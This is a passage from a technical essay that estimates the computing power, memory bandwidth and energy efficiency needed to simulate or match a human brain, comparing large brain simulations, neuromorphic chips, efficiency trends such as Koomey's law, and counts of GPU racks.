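| Read one byte from every synapse each millisecond | 63 | 630 |
| Read one byte for each spike | 0.006 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.6 |

The last row is optimistic because memory chips deliver data in blocks, typically of 32 bytes or more. If the program used only one byte from each 32-byte block, the top figure would rise from 0.6 to 20 racks. Simulators reduce this waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together, so that one spike uses a run of neighbouring bytes. But spreading the brain over many GPUs breaks up these runs. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, each neuron has about 1,200 outgoing connections on average. If these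 were scattered at random over the 360 GPUs in five racks, each GPU would hold only three or four. Most of the brain's connections are local, so placing neighbouring neurons on the same GPU would keep the runs longer.

If a machine read only active synapses, memory size would be the main limit. At one byte per synapse, the 5 to 48 racks needed for storage have far more bandwidth than the spikes require, even if much of it is wasted.

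Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method, counting operations for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose voltage, and fire on reaching a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments described by Hodgkin-Huxley equations and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model forms long-term memories or includes the slower chemical signals that alter how circuits behave.

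The report's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that simulating a human brain would require about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. At FP16, the format used for the estimates, 35 Vera Rubin racks have that peak speed, but holding the data takes 48 to 145 racks. A mouse brain would require 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes, so a tenth of a rack would meet both requirements.

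Bandwidth could be a much tighter limit than either. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such simulations typically update everything every 0.1 milliseconds. Reading 1 to 3 petabytes that often would take 6,000 to 19,000 racks. They estimate that processing synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the computation by a few orders of magnitude, even if the neurons still need constant updates. The saving shrinks in densely connected networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of so many events adds substantial overhead.

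They conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic speed, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. By their figures, peak FLOP/s has grown 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,000 times the speed but only 540 times the memory.

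### Simulations at the scale of a human brain

Memory was already the obstacle to whole-brain simulation a decade ago. JARA's *Ready for Exascale* reports that the simulator NEST has been able to handle about 1% of the brain's neurons since 2014, but that this took all the main memory of some of the largest computers of the time. TOP500's *Software breakthrough paves the way for full brain simulations on exascale supercomputers* attributes part of the problem to how NEST organised data on each node, so faster processors alone wouldn't have helped.

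The cerebellum was easier to simulate than the whole brain because many of its neurons have few connections, though it has most of the brain's neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues modelled 68 billion of them with only 5.4 trillion synapses, on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and firing rates in one cell type were similar to those measured in animals.

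Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai went on to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes their model, which ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. They based the layout on scans of one person, the paper's corresponding author. Neurons in the cortex had an average of 1,000 incoming synapses, and those in the cerebellum had only 100. The group attributes these low counts to limited bandwidth and notes that a real neuron can have 10,000.

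The GPUs have 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues say the Fudan model doesn't store information about individual synapses, which would explain how it fits in memory.

One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The computing time less than doubled while the number of spikes more than quadrupled. A straight line through these figures suggests the simulation would still be about 50 times slower than real time if the neurons hardly fired. So the low firing rates that Carlsmith assumes might not make a program like this much faster.

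With neurons firing at 7 spikes per second, each GPU processed about 370 million spikes through synapses per second. For one Vera Rubin rack to handle 10^13 per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, each of its GPUs would have to process nearly 400 times as many. The GPUs' memory bandwidth might allow this, but nobody has shown that a brain simulator can use it that efficiently.

The Fudan group compared the model with brain scans that measure blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. While the subject rested, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, after the group had adjusted the model to fit the real ones. While he rated pictures, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. The model's activity also predicted his ratings to some extent, with a correlation of 0.575.

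This is weak evidence that the model works like a brain. The group fitted a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 connections each, and found that larger versions gave highly consistent signals. If a network 430 times smaller matches the scans about as well, the match can't show that the full model's extra neurons do anything useful.

CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026, is probably the largest simulation so far by number of synapses. It has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and runs on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. It achieved 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of those nodes' FP64 peak of 2.2 × 10^18. Part of that peak probably comes from matrix units, which a spiking simulation can hardly use for its main work. The group reports a computing time of about 2,900 seconds but doesn't say how many seconds of brain activity that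 covered, so the simulation's slowdown is unknown.

CerebroSim also shows why links between computers matter. The network is fastest with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, but the average message in the simulation is 357 bytes. If full speed requires 8,000 bytes, sending these messages one by one would use only about 4% of a link's bandwidth. In Feng and colleagues' model, spikes take an average of 76 time-steps to travel along an axon, which gives the program time to bundle spikes going the same way and send them while the processors do other work. This made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than a standard method in which every process receives a lot of data it doesn't need.

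Adding nodes helps less once each node has too little computing to do while data moves between them. When the group simulated half a brain on 9,216 nodes, it got 93% of the ideal speed-up over 2,304 nodes. On 18,432 nodes, it got 71%. So a simulation that runs 65 times slower than real time might need more than 65 times as many racks to reach real time.

Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team at the Jülich research centre, led by Markus Diesmann, intends to run a human-scale simulation on Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues, who include Diesmann, project that JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. Their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, they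 had a few GPUs build their share of a network without simulating any activity. This tests whether the network fits in memory, but not how fast it would run.

The same group simulated 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, each represented by a square millimetre, on 32 V100 GPUs. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Arithmetic speed clearly wasn't the problem, because even if each neuron fired ten times a second, a V100 would have had about 200,000 FLOP available for every spike through a synapse.

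### A more detailed mouse cortex

All of these simulations use neurons without dendrites. In November 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a much more detailed model of a smaller brain region, the whole cortex of a mouse (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on Fugaku. Each neuron has many compartments, and the model tracks the flow of charged particles and the membrane voltage in each compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*.

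Feng and colleagues report that the mouse brain simulation on Fugaku used 145,728 nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is less than 2% of Fugaku's speed on the TOP500 benchmark. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

If those two figures describe the same run, simulating one second took up to 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. This is close to the 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron of Beniaguev's seven-layer network, though the programs have little in common. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's range. This is the computing power needed to simulate neurons at this level of detail, but the result doesn't show that the detail is necessary.

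The whole of Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts on the TOP500 benchmark. If the simulation drew a similar amount, simulating each second of mouse activity took up to about a billion joules, while a human brain uses 20 joules per second.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain now look technically feasible. But he warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and said biological realism would require much more experimental data.

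| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | No dendrites | 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Fudan's human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | No dendrites | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | No dendrites | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | No dendrites | 32 GPUs | 15 |
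| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips are designed to avoid the wait for data by copying the brain's layout. They split memory into small pieces, each next to a simple processor, and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, put a million neurons and 256 million synapses on one chip.

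Intel's Hala Point, built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. Intel announced the machine in 2024 with a maximum power of 2,600 watts, or about 440,000 neurons per watt. Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey in 2025, with more than 2 billion neurons, more than 100 billion synapses and a typical power of about 2,000 watts, or a million neurons per watt. The brain has 4.3 billion neurons per watt, thousands of times as many as either machine.

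Darwin Monkey's advantage over Hala Point disappears if you count synapses instead of neurons. Both machines have about 50 million synapses per watt, because Darwin Monkey has only about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with 110 in Hala Point and 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain. The brain has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses per watt as either machine.

Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would together draw 2 megawatts. Five Vera Rubin racks could store as many synapses at one byte per synapse and would draw a little over 1 megawatt. But Hala Point can compute with its synapses where they are stored, and Intel says the machine can run all its neurons 20 times faster than biological ones. Every simulation in the table above whose speed is known ran at least 15 times slower than real time.

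SpiNNaker2 grew out of work at the University of Manchester and Dresden University of Technology. Each chip contains 152 small general-purpose processors that run neuron models in software. A more detailed model leaves room for fewer neurons, so the number of neurons per watt depends on the model.

None of these figures converts simply into FLOP/s. A neuromorphic chip typically responds to a spike by adding a small whole number to a running total, and does nothing at synapses where no spike arrives. If each of Hala Point's synapses receives one spike per second and each spike counts as one FLOP, the machine performs about 10^11 FLOP/s. A conventional program that updated the same synapses every millisecond would need a thousand times as many operations to get the same result. At 2,600 watts, Hala Point's efficiency is therefore either 5 × 10^7 or 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt, depending on which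 operations are counted. Both are far below a Vera Rubin rack's peak of 5.5 × 10^12 at FP8, but a rack that did one operation per byte would reach only about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt.

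## How fast operations per watt are improving, and where the limits lie

Neuromorphic machines are still rare, so future rack counts depend mostly on how much conventional chips improve. Operations per watt have risen for as long as electronic computers have existed, though more slowly since about 2000.

### Koomey's law

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) traced the energy efficiency of computers from ENIAC, the American machine announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. For each machine, they divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Most of the speeds came from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now called Koomey's law. Over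 63 years, efficiency improved roughly a trillionfold.

The trend began before the microchip. The efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years, partly because hot tubes failed more often, which gave designers good reason to use less power. But individual machines varied widely around the trend. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing tubes, the best computers were about a hundred times as efficient as the worst, and even in the 2000s machines from the same year differed by a factor of two or three.

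The law's doubling time of 1.57 years is an average up to 2009, so it includes several years of slower progress. Summaries often say instead that the law held until 2000, and AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for 1945 to 2000. Koomey later analysed the years after 2000 separately in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years. New data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 followed almost exactly the same line. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* shows that slowing from a doubling every year and a half to one every two and a half years cuts the gain over a decade from 100-fold to 16-fold.

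Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the practice of lowering a chip's voltage in step with the size of its transistors. Switching a transistor or wire between 0 and 1 uses energy proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. If engineers halve both the size and the voltage, the capacitance halves and the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, so each switch uses an eighth as much energy. If they halve only the size, each switch uses half as much energy as before.

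Chipmakers had to stop lowering the voltage because transistors leak current even when they are off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, the current falls by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts below the threshold at which it turns on, so lowering that threshold by 120 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. Transistors with a different shape have since reduced leakage greatly, but chips still run at roughly 0.7 volts.

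### Growth rates for AI hardware

A 2023 study by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the FP32 efficiency of GPUs had doubled about every 2.7 years over the previous 15 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a faster rate for leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips), equivalent to doubling every two years. In 2026 Epoch AI still put the rate at roughly 40% a year.

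*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures the efficiency of whole installations instead of chips. It fits a trend to 57 AI supercomputers that were each among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Their efficiency, calculated as peak 16-bit speed divided by the power of the whole data centre, grew 1.34-fold a year. The paper compares this with 1.31-fold a year for the most efficient machines on the TOP500 list, using data from Benhari and colleagues.

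| What was measured | Number format | Period | Watts counted | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds | Mixed | 1946–2009 | Whole computer | 56% | 1.57 |
| The same, later years only | Mixed | 2000–2009 | Whole computer | 31% | 2.6 |
| GPUs | FP32 | 15 years to 2023 | Chip | 29% | 2.7 |
| Leading AI chips | Not stated | Not stated | Chip | 40% | 2 |
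| Leading AI supercomputers | FP16 | 2019–2025 | Data centre | 34% | 2.4 |
| Most efficient TOP500 machines | FP64 | 2013–2023 | Supercomputer | 31% | 2.6 |

The rates since 2000 disagree less than they seem to. Pilz and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43 for their rate, which includes all the others. Most of the systems in their data used one of three Nvidia chips, the V100, the A100 or the H100, and efficiency jumped whenever a new one appeared. A trend based on three jumps can change noticeably if the period starts or ends a year later.

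Some of the remaining difference is real, because the FP32 study covers a format that GPU designers have neglected in favour of lower-precision ones. Leading chips also improve faster than average ones. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year in the top AI supercomputers, compared with 1.38-fold for AI chips in general at FP16.

Counting the whole data centre's power changes the measured rate of improvement less than one might expect. Where Pilz and colleagues had no reported power figure, they estimated it from the number and type of chips, assuming that chips always use the same share of the computing equipment's power. They also assumed that cooling and power conversion followed industry averages, which improved efficiency by less than 5% a year. So their result mostly reflects the chips and can't show whether the rest of the rack has become more efficient.

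### A record that has stopped moving

The Green500 list ranks the TOP500 supercomputers by their measured efficiency on a benchmark that solves a very large set of equations at FP64. TOP500 (2026) puts KAIROS, a 46-kilowatt machine at the University of Toulouse, first in June 2026 with 73.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt. KAIROS was first again in November, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that none of the ten most efficient machines had changed position since June.

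In November 2024 the second-place machine already had a score of 70.9 (TOP500, 2024). The record has therefore risen by less than 4% in two years.

Smaller machines tend to score higher. Second-placed ROMEO-2025 has the same design as KAIROS, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) attributes its slightly lower score to its larger size. Among the largest machines, El Capitan scores 60.9 and LineShine 52.1, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). The scores may also overstate the machines' efficiency. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives only 66, so its official score probably comes from a separate run tuned to save electricity.

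The organisers blame the standstill on AI companies, which are buying up the chips and memory that new supercomputers need. Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 list, the fewest ever. The three most efficient all use Nvidia's GH200, which dates from 2023.

That explanation is incomplete, because newer AI chips wouldn't necessarily help. At FP64, a Vera Rubin rack has a peak of about 10 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt, a seventh of what KAIROS achieves on a real program. Emulating FP64 with lower-precision arithmetic raises the peak to between 63 × 10^9 and 76 × 10^9, about the same as KAIROS. The Green500 is therefore a poor guide to the efficiency of AI hardware at low precision, where the progress has been.

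### Where the gains came from

Nvidia rates the V100, released in 2017, at 300 watts, the same as its predecessor, the P100, so any gain in speed is an equal gain in operations per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, the V100 is about 1.5 times as fast as the P100 at FP32, thanks to denser transistors, a larger chip and better circuits. Switching from FP32 to FP16 doubles the V100's speed, and using its matrix units, which the P100 lacked, multiplies the FP16 speed by about four. Moving from FP32 on the P100 to FP16 matrix multiplication on the V100 raised efficiency by a factor of 11, but a program that couldn't be changed gained only a factor of 1.5.

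Matrix units save energy because one instruction starts many multiplications, and each number fetched is used in several of them. An ordinary unit uses much more energy reading instructions and fetching inputs. Nvidia could get the saving from introducing matrix units only once, although it has since made them larger.

FP16 speed rose about eightfold from the V100 to the H100, which both have matrix units. Power rose from 300 to 700 watts, so efficiency improved about 3.5-fold in just over five years, or 27% a year. Much of this gain probably came from denser transistors, since manufacturing moved from what the chip-maker TSMC calls its 12-nanometre process to a version of its 4-nanometre process.

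Packaging does more for speed than for efficiency. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has two dies where the H100 has one. According to Epoch AI's figures, it is 2.2 times as fast as an H100 at FP16, but only 1.1 times as fast per die. A second die roughly doubles the power as well as the speed, though placing the dies side by side shortens the links between them.

Packing more GPUs into a rack has also reduced the share of power that goes to other equipment. The 40-kilowatt H100 rack used 1.8 watts in total for each watt its GPUs could draw, while Epoch AI estimates 1.53 for the GB200 rack. That difference improved efficiency by about 17%. FP16 efficiency almost doubled between these two racks, so the GPUs themselves must have become about 1.6 times as efficient.

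The next step, to Vera Rubin, brought gains mainly at FP8 and FP4.

### Holding the number format fixed

The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of format. The table compares the H100 rack of 2022 with the Vera Rubin rack of 2026, using dense peak speeds and rack power. The upper figures are based on Vera Rubin reaching its full speed on 190 kilowatts, which is probably optimistic.

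| Formats compared | Vera Rubin efficiency relative to H100 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 on both, without matrix units | 0.8–0.9 | −7% to −2% |
| FP16 on both | 1.6–1.9 | 12–18% |
| FP8 on both | 3.5–4.2 | 36–43% |
| FP8 on H100, FP4 on Vera Rubin | 7–8 | 62–70% |
| FP16 on H100, FP4 on Vera Rubin | 14–17 | 93–102% |

Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year fits the FP8 figures well. Comparing headline speeds as they move from FP16 down to FP4 would suggest that efficiency doubles every year, but efficiency at FP16 has improved by less than 20% a year.

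The relevant row depends on the type of brain model. A model that adds an 8-bit weight for each spike could in principle use the FP8 gain, if the rack could fetch the weights fast enough. A detailed simulation with Hodgkin-Huxley equations needs precision closer to FP32, at which the newest rack is slightly less efficient than one from four years earlier.

Lower precision can't keep adding to the growth rate for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. On Vera Rubin, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as FP16, partly because Nvidia favoured FP8, and FP4 is twice as fast as FP8. If each further halving multiplied the speed by two to four, the two together would multiply it by 4 to 16.

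Brain models may not be able to use even that much, since FP4 is already too coarse for the synapses Bartol's group measured. Developers can train an AI model to work with coarse numbers, but someone copying a particular brain has to reproduce its existing weights. If Carlsmith is right that a brain model needs about 8 bits, it has already gained all it can from lower precision.

### How efficient conventional chips could become

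Ho and colleagues estimated an upper limit for CMOS, the technology behind almost all of today's processors. They considered 4-bit operations, because these use the least energy, and added up the two largest uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. They calculated that leakage would be small enough to ignore.

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

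The estimate of energy per switch starts from Landauer's minimum. A transistor using only that much would make far too many errors, so the estimate allows 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, about ten to a few hundred times the minimum.

A simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and typically about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so their lowest plausible estimate is 30 switches per operation. Their highest is 3,000, which allows for the circuits that control the arithmetic. Real chips have a lot of this overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it does per cycle. Even if only a third of them work on FP16, that is ten times as many as an FP16 multiplier alone should need.

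Ho and colleagues assumed one wire per switch, with an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 today. They allowed the voltage to fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. The wires' capacitance per metre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, but they allowed for anywhere from no improvement to a tenfold one.

They then drew values at random from all these ranges many thousands of times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. The standard deviation was a factor of five, so a limit of 10^15 or 2 × 10^16 would not be surprising.

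The energy an ideal multiplier needs is roughly proportional to the square of the number of bits, which makes the limit 16 times lower at FP16. On that basis, the H100 could improve 207-fold before reaching it. The same calculation for a Rubin GPU, at its full 2,300 watts, gives:

| Format | Estimated limit (operations per joule) | Rubin GPU | Remaining improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310-fold |
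| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 155-fold |
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 170-fold |

More room remains at FP4 because Rubin's FP4 speed is only about nine times its FP16 speed, not 16 times. At FP8, the H100 had room for a 415-fold improvement. Nvidia has since achieved a 2.7-fold improvement, which leaves 155-fold. At 40% a year, that would take about 15 years. If the true limit is five times higher or lower, reaching it would take about five years longer or shorter.

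Operations per watt probably can't keep growing by 40% a year until then. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projects that the spacing of transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that the voltage will fall only to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion, the energy needed to charge one will fall by a factor of just 1.7 in 15 years, whereas growth of 40% a year would multiply operations per watt by 156. Nearly all of that gain would have to come from simpler control circuits and more specialised chips, which can remove overhead only once, or from an advance that isn't in the roadmap.

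The limit also depends on low voltages. Ho and colleagues chose a range centred on about 0.25 volts. One study they cite found that test circuits used the least energy at around 0.2 volts, but another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. Charging the wires at 0.5 volts would take four times as much energy as at 0.25 volts.

Landauer's bound is much further away. A Rubin GPU uses about 1.3 × 10^-13 joules per FP8 operation. The bound at room temperature is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, so if the operation erases only 8 bits, the GPU uses nearly 6 million times the minimum. If it erases 512, as existing multiplier designs do, the factor is about 90,000. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could become 10^11 times more efficient, and by 2009 they had improved 40,000-fold, according to Koomey and colleagues.

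A CMOS chip at Ho and colleagues' limit would still use tens of thousands of times the minimum energy for an 8-bit operation. Their estimate applies only to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic apart and lose the energy of every switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could in theory pass the limit, as could analog circuits or chips that compute inside their memory.

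### The energy used to move data

Arithmetic is often not what uses the most energy. Ho and colleagues give rough figures for current chips, which I've converted here from bits to bytes where they concern data:

| Action | Energy (picojoules, or 10^-12 joules) |
|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one byte across a chip | 5 |
| Sending one byte to another chip | 8–80 |
| Reading one byte from main memory | 40 |

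Reading a one-byte weight from memory uses about 270 times as much energy as an FP16 operation. AI programs avoid most of this energy use by reusing each weight they read. A program that reads a weight for every spike and uses it once can't do more than 2.5 × 10^10 operations per joule at this energy per read, however efficient the arithmetic units are. That is less than 0.5% of the Vera Rubin rack's peak FP8 performance per watt.

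Better transistors do little to reduce the energy needed to charge wires, because a wire's capacitance depends mainly on its length. As transistors shrank, wires used a growing share of the power, and in a 2004 study they already accounted for about half of the power used for switching. Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic units, so their limit is too optimistic for any program that uses most of its energy on memory.

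### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain running on 20 watts has an equivalent efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per watt, nine times that of the Vera Rubin rack at its FP8 peak. Carlsmith's whole range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts the brain's equivalent efficiency between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per watt. The rack is already eleven times as efficient as the low end of that range, and the high end is about four times Ho and colleagues' limit for FP8.

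Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued in 2022 that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows for a conventional, irreversible computer of its size. If he is right, such computers will match the brain's performance per watt only when they have little room left to improve.

His argument starts with wires, which take up most of the brain's volume. He divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long, roughly an electron's wavelength at these energies, and assumes that each segment must use enough energy to carry a bit reliably. This comes to about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, close to what wires on real chips use. He estimates that the brain has about 10^9 metres of axons and dendrites. If each carries about 10 bits per second, signalling needs at least 1 watt.

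He then estimates the minimum power for synapses. In an analog device, precision depends on the number of charged particles, because random variation matters less when there are more of them. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many particles, so 8 bits takes about 65,000, which he rounds to 100,000. At the brain's low voltages, this works out to about 10^-15 joules per operation, or 0.1 to 1 watt for 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. Adding the wires brings the minimum to 1 to 2 watts. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts.

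Cannell also thought GPUs were closer to their limits than most people assumed. He estimated that the GPUs of 2021 used 10 to 100 times the minimum energy for their transistors and wires, and expected them to improve less than tenfold in practice. Ho and colleagues' method gives a possible 370-fold improvement for the A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. FP16 efficiency has since risen 2.2-fold, which is consistent with both estimates.

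According to Cannell, the brain's main advantage is that it keeps its weights in place. A GPU has to move every weight several centimetres, while the brain sends only its neurons' outputs that far, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. He calculates that reading 10^15 bits from memory once takes 3,000 joules, while Ho and colleagues' figures give 5,000 joules.

The most technical of critics' several objections is that a wire has no fixed minimum energy per nanometre. The energy to charge a wire depends on its capacitance and the square of the voltage. At 0.7 volts, Ho and colleagues' figures for today's wires give Cannell's 10^-19 joules per nanometre, but with their most optimistic assumptions, the figure is 500 times lower.

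One critic pointed out that a 100-metre copper Ethernet cable carrying 10 billion bits per second in each direction takes 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10^-21 joules per bit per nanometre, or 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's figure for reliable wires. Cannell replied that his model predicts the capacitance of ordinary wires almost exactly, a match he considered too close to be a coincidence. But a correct capacitance doesn't rule out a lower voltage. The cable is a fair counterexample to a universal limit, though the brain couldn't use anything so thick for its billions of connections.

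The figure for synapses depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. With the 4.7 bits that Bartol's group estimated, a synapse would need about a hundredth as many particles, and the minimum power for all synapses would be between 1 and 10 milliwatts. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but argues that the few precise ones would account for most of the total.

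A more basic objection is that Cannell measures how efficiently the brain does what it does, but doesn't show that intelligence requires all of it. Neurons are too slow for a method that takes thousands of steps in quick succession, even if it needs far fewer operations overall, but a computer could use it. Cannell replied that the resemblance between image classifiers and the visual cortex suggests that evolution and engineers arrived at similar solutions because both were efficient. The resemblance is reasonable evidence for the early stages of vision but much weaker evidence for planning or mathematics, and Cannell accepts that brains are very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

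Other critics accept that the brain may be very efficient but think this hardly matters. If a machine as capable as a person drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain, it would use 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. Electricity also costs little compared with today's chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that powering an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price.

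Cannell largely agreed that electricity isn't the constraint today and said the supply of GPUs is. He thought electricity could become a constraint if such machines were very common, since even 5 terawatts, which he said was more than the world produces, would run only 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each. Efficiency also matters more for a robot that has to carry its own power supply.

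## The number of racks today and in future years

We can now replace the invented rack with real ones. At FP8, the format closest to Carlsmith's guess about the brain's precision, a Vera Rubin NVL72 has a dense peak of 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A GB200 NVL72, from the previous Blackwell generation, has a dense peak of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, can be used to check the GB200 figure. Epoch AI counts the site's first 110,000 GB200 GPUs as equal to 278,000 H100s, each of which does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, 72 GB200s do about 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second. The owner's stock-market filing lists about 210 megawatts for the 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to include their servers. That is 137 kilowatts per 72 GPUs, near the top of the 120 to 140 kilowatt range that valley.town gives for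 the rack.

An ordinary rack has no standard speed, because operators fill it with whatever machines they need. As a rough guide, Fugaku, which has no GPUs, gets about 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt, so 7.8 kilowatts of similar processors would deliver a little over 10^14 FLOP/s. The most efficient supercomputers of 2023 reached 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt, according to Pilz and colleagues, which would raise the figure to 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Both are FP64 speeds, and ordinary processors can do several times as many operations on 8-bit numbers. The table assumes 10^14 FLOP/s, so its counts for ordinary racks could easily be ten times too high.

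The table assumes 40% utilisation. Pilz and colleagues use that figure for the largest AI training runs, and so does *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Ordinary rack, peak | Ordinary rack, 40% | GB200, peak | GB200, 40% | Vera Rubin, peak | Vera Rubin, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1/36,000 | 1/14,000 | 1/130,000 | 1/50,000 |
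| 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 10 | 25 | 1/360 | 1/140 | 1/1,300 | 1/500 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 10^18 (spiking network) | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 10^21 (under 10% chance of needing more) | 10 million | 25 million | 2,800 | 6,900 | 790 | 2,000 |
| 10^22 (detailed electrical model) | 100 million | 250 million | 28,000 | 69,000 | 7,900 | 20,000 |
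| 10^25 (model with cell chemistry) | 100 billion | 250 billion | 28 million | 69 million | 7.9 million | 20 million |

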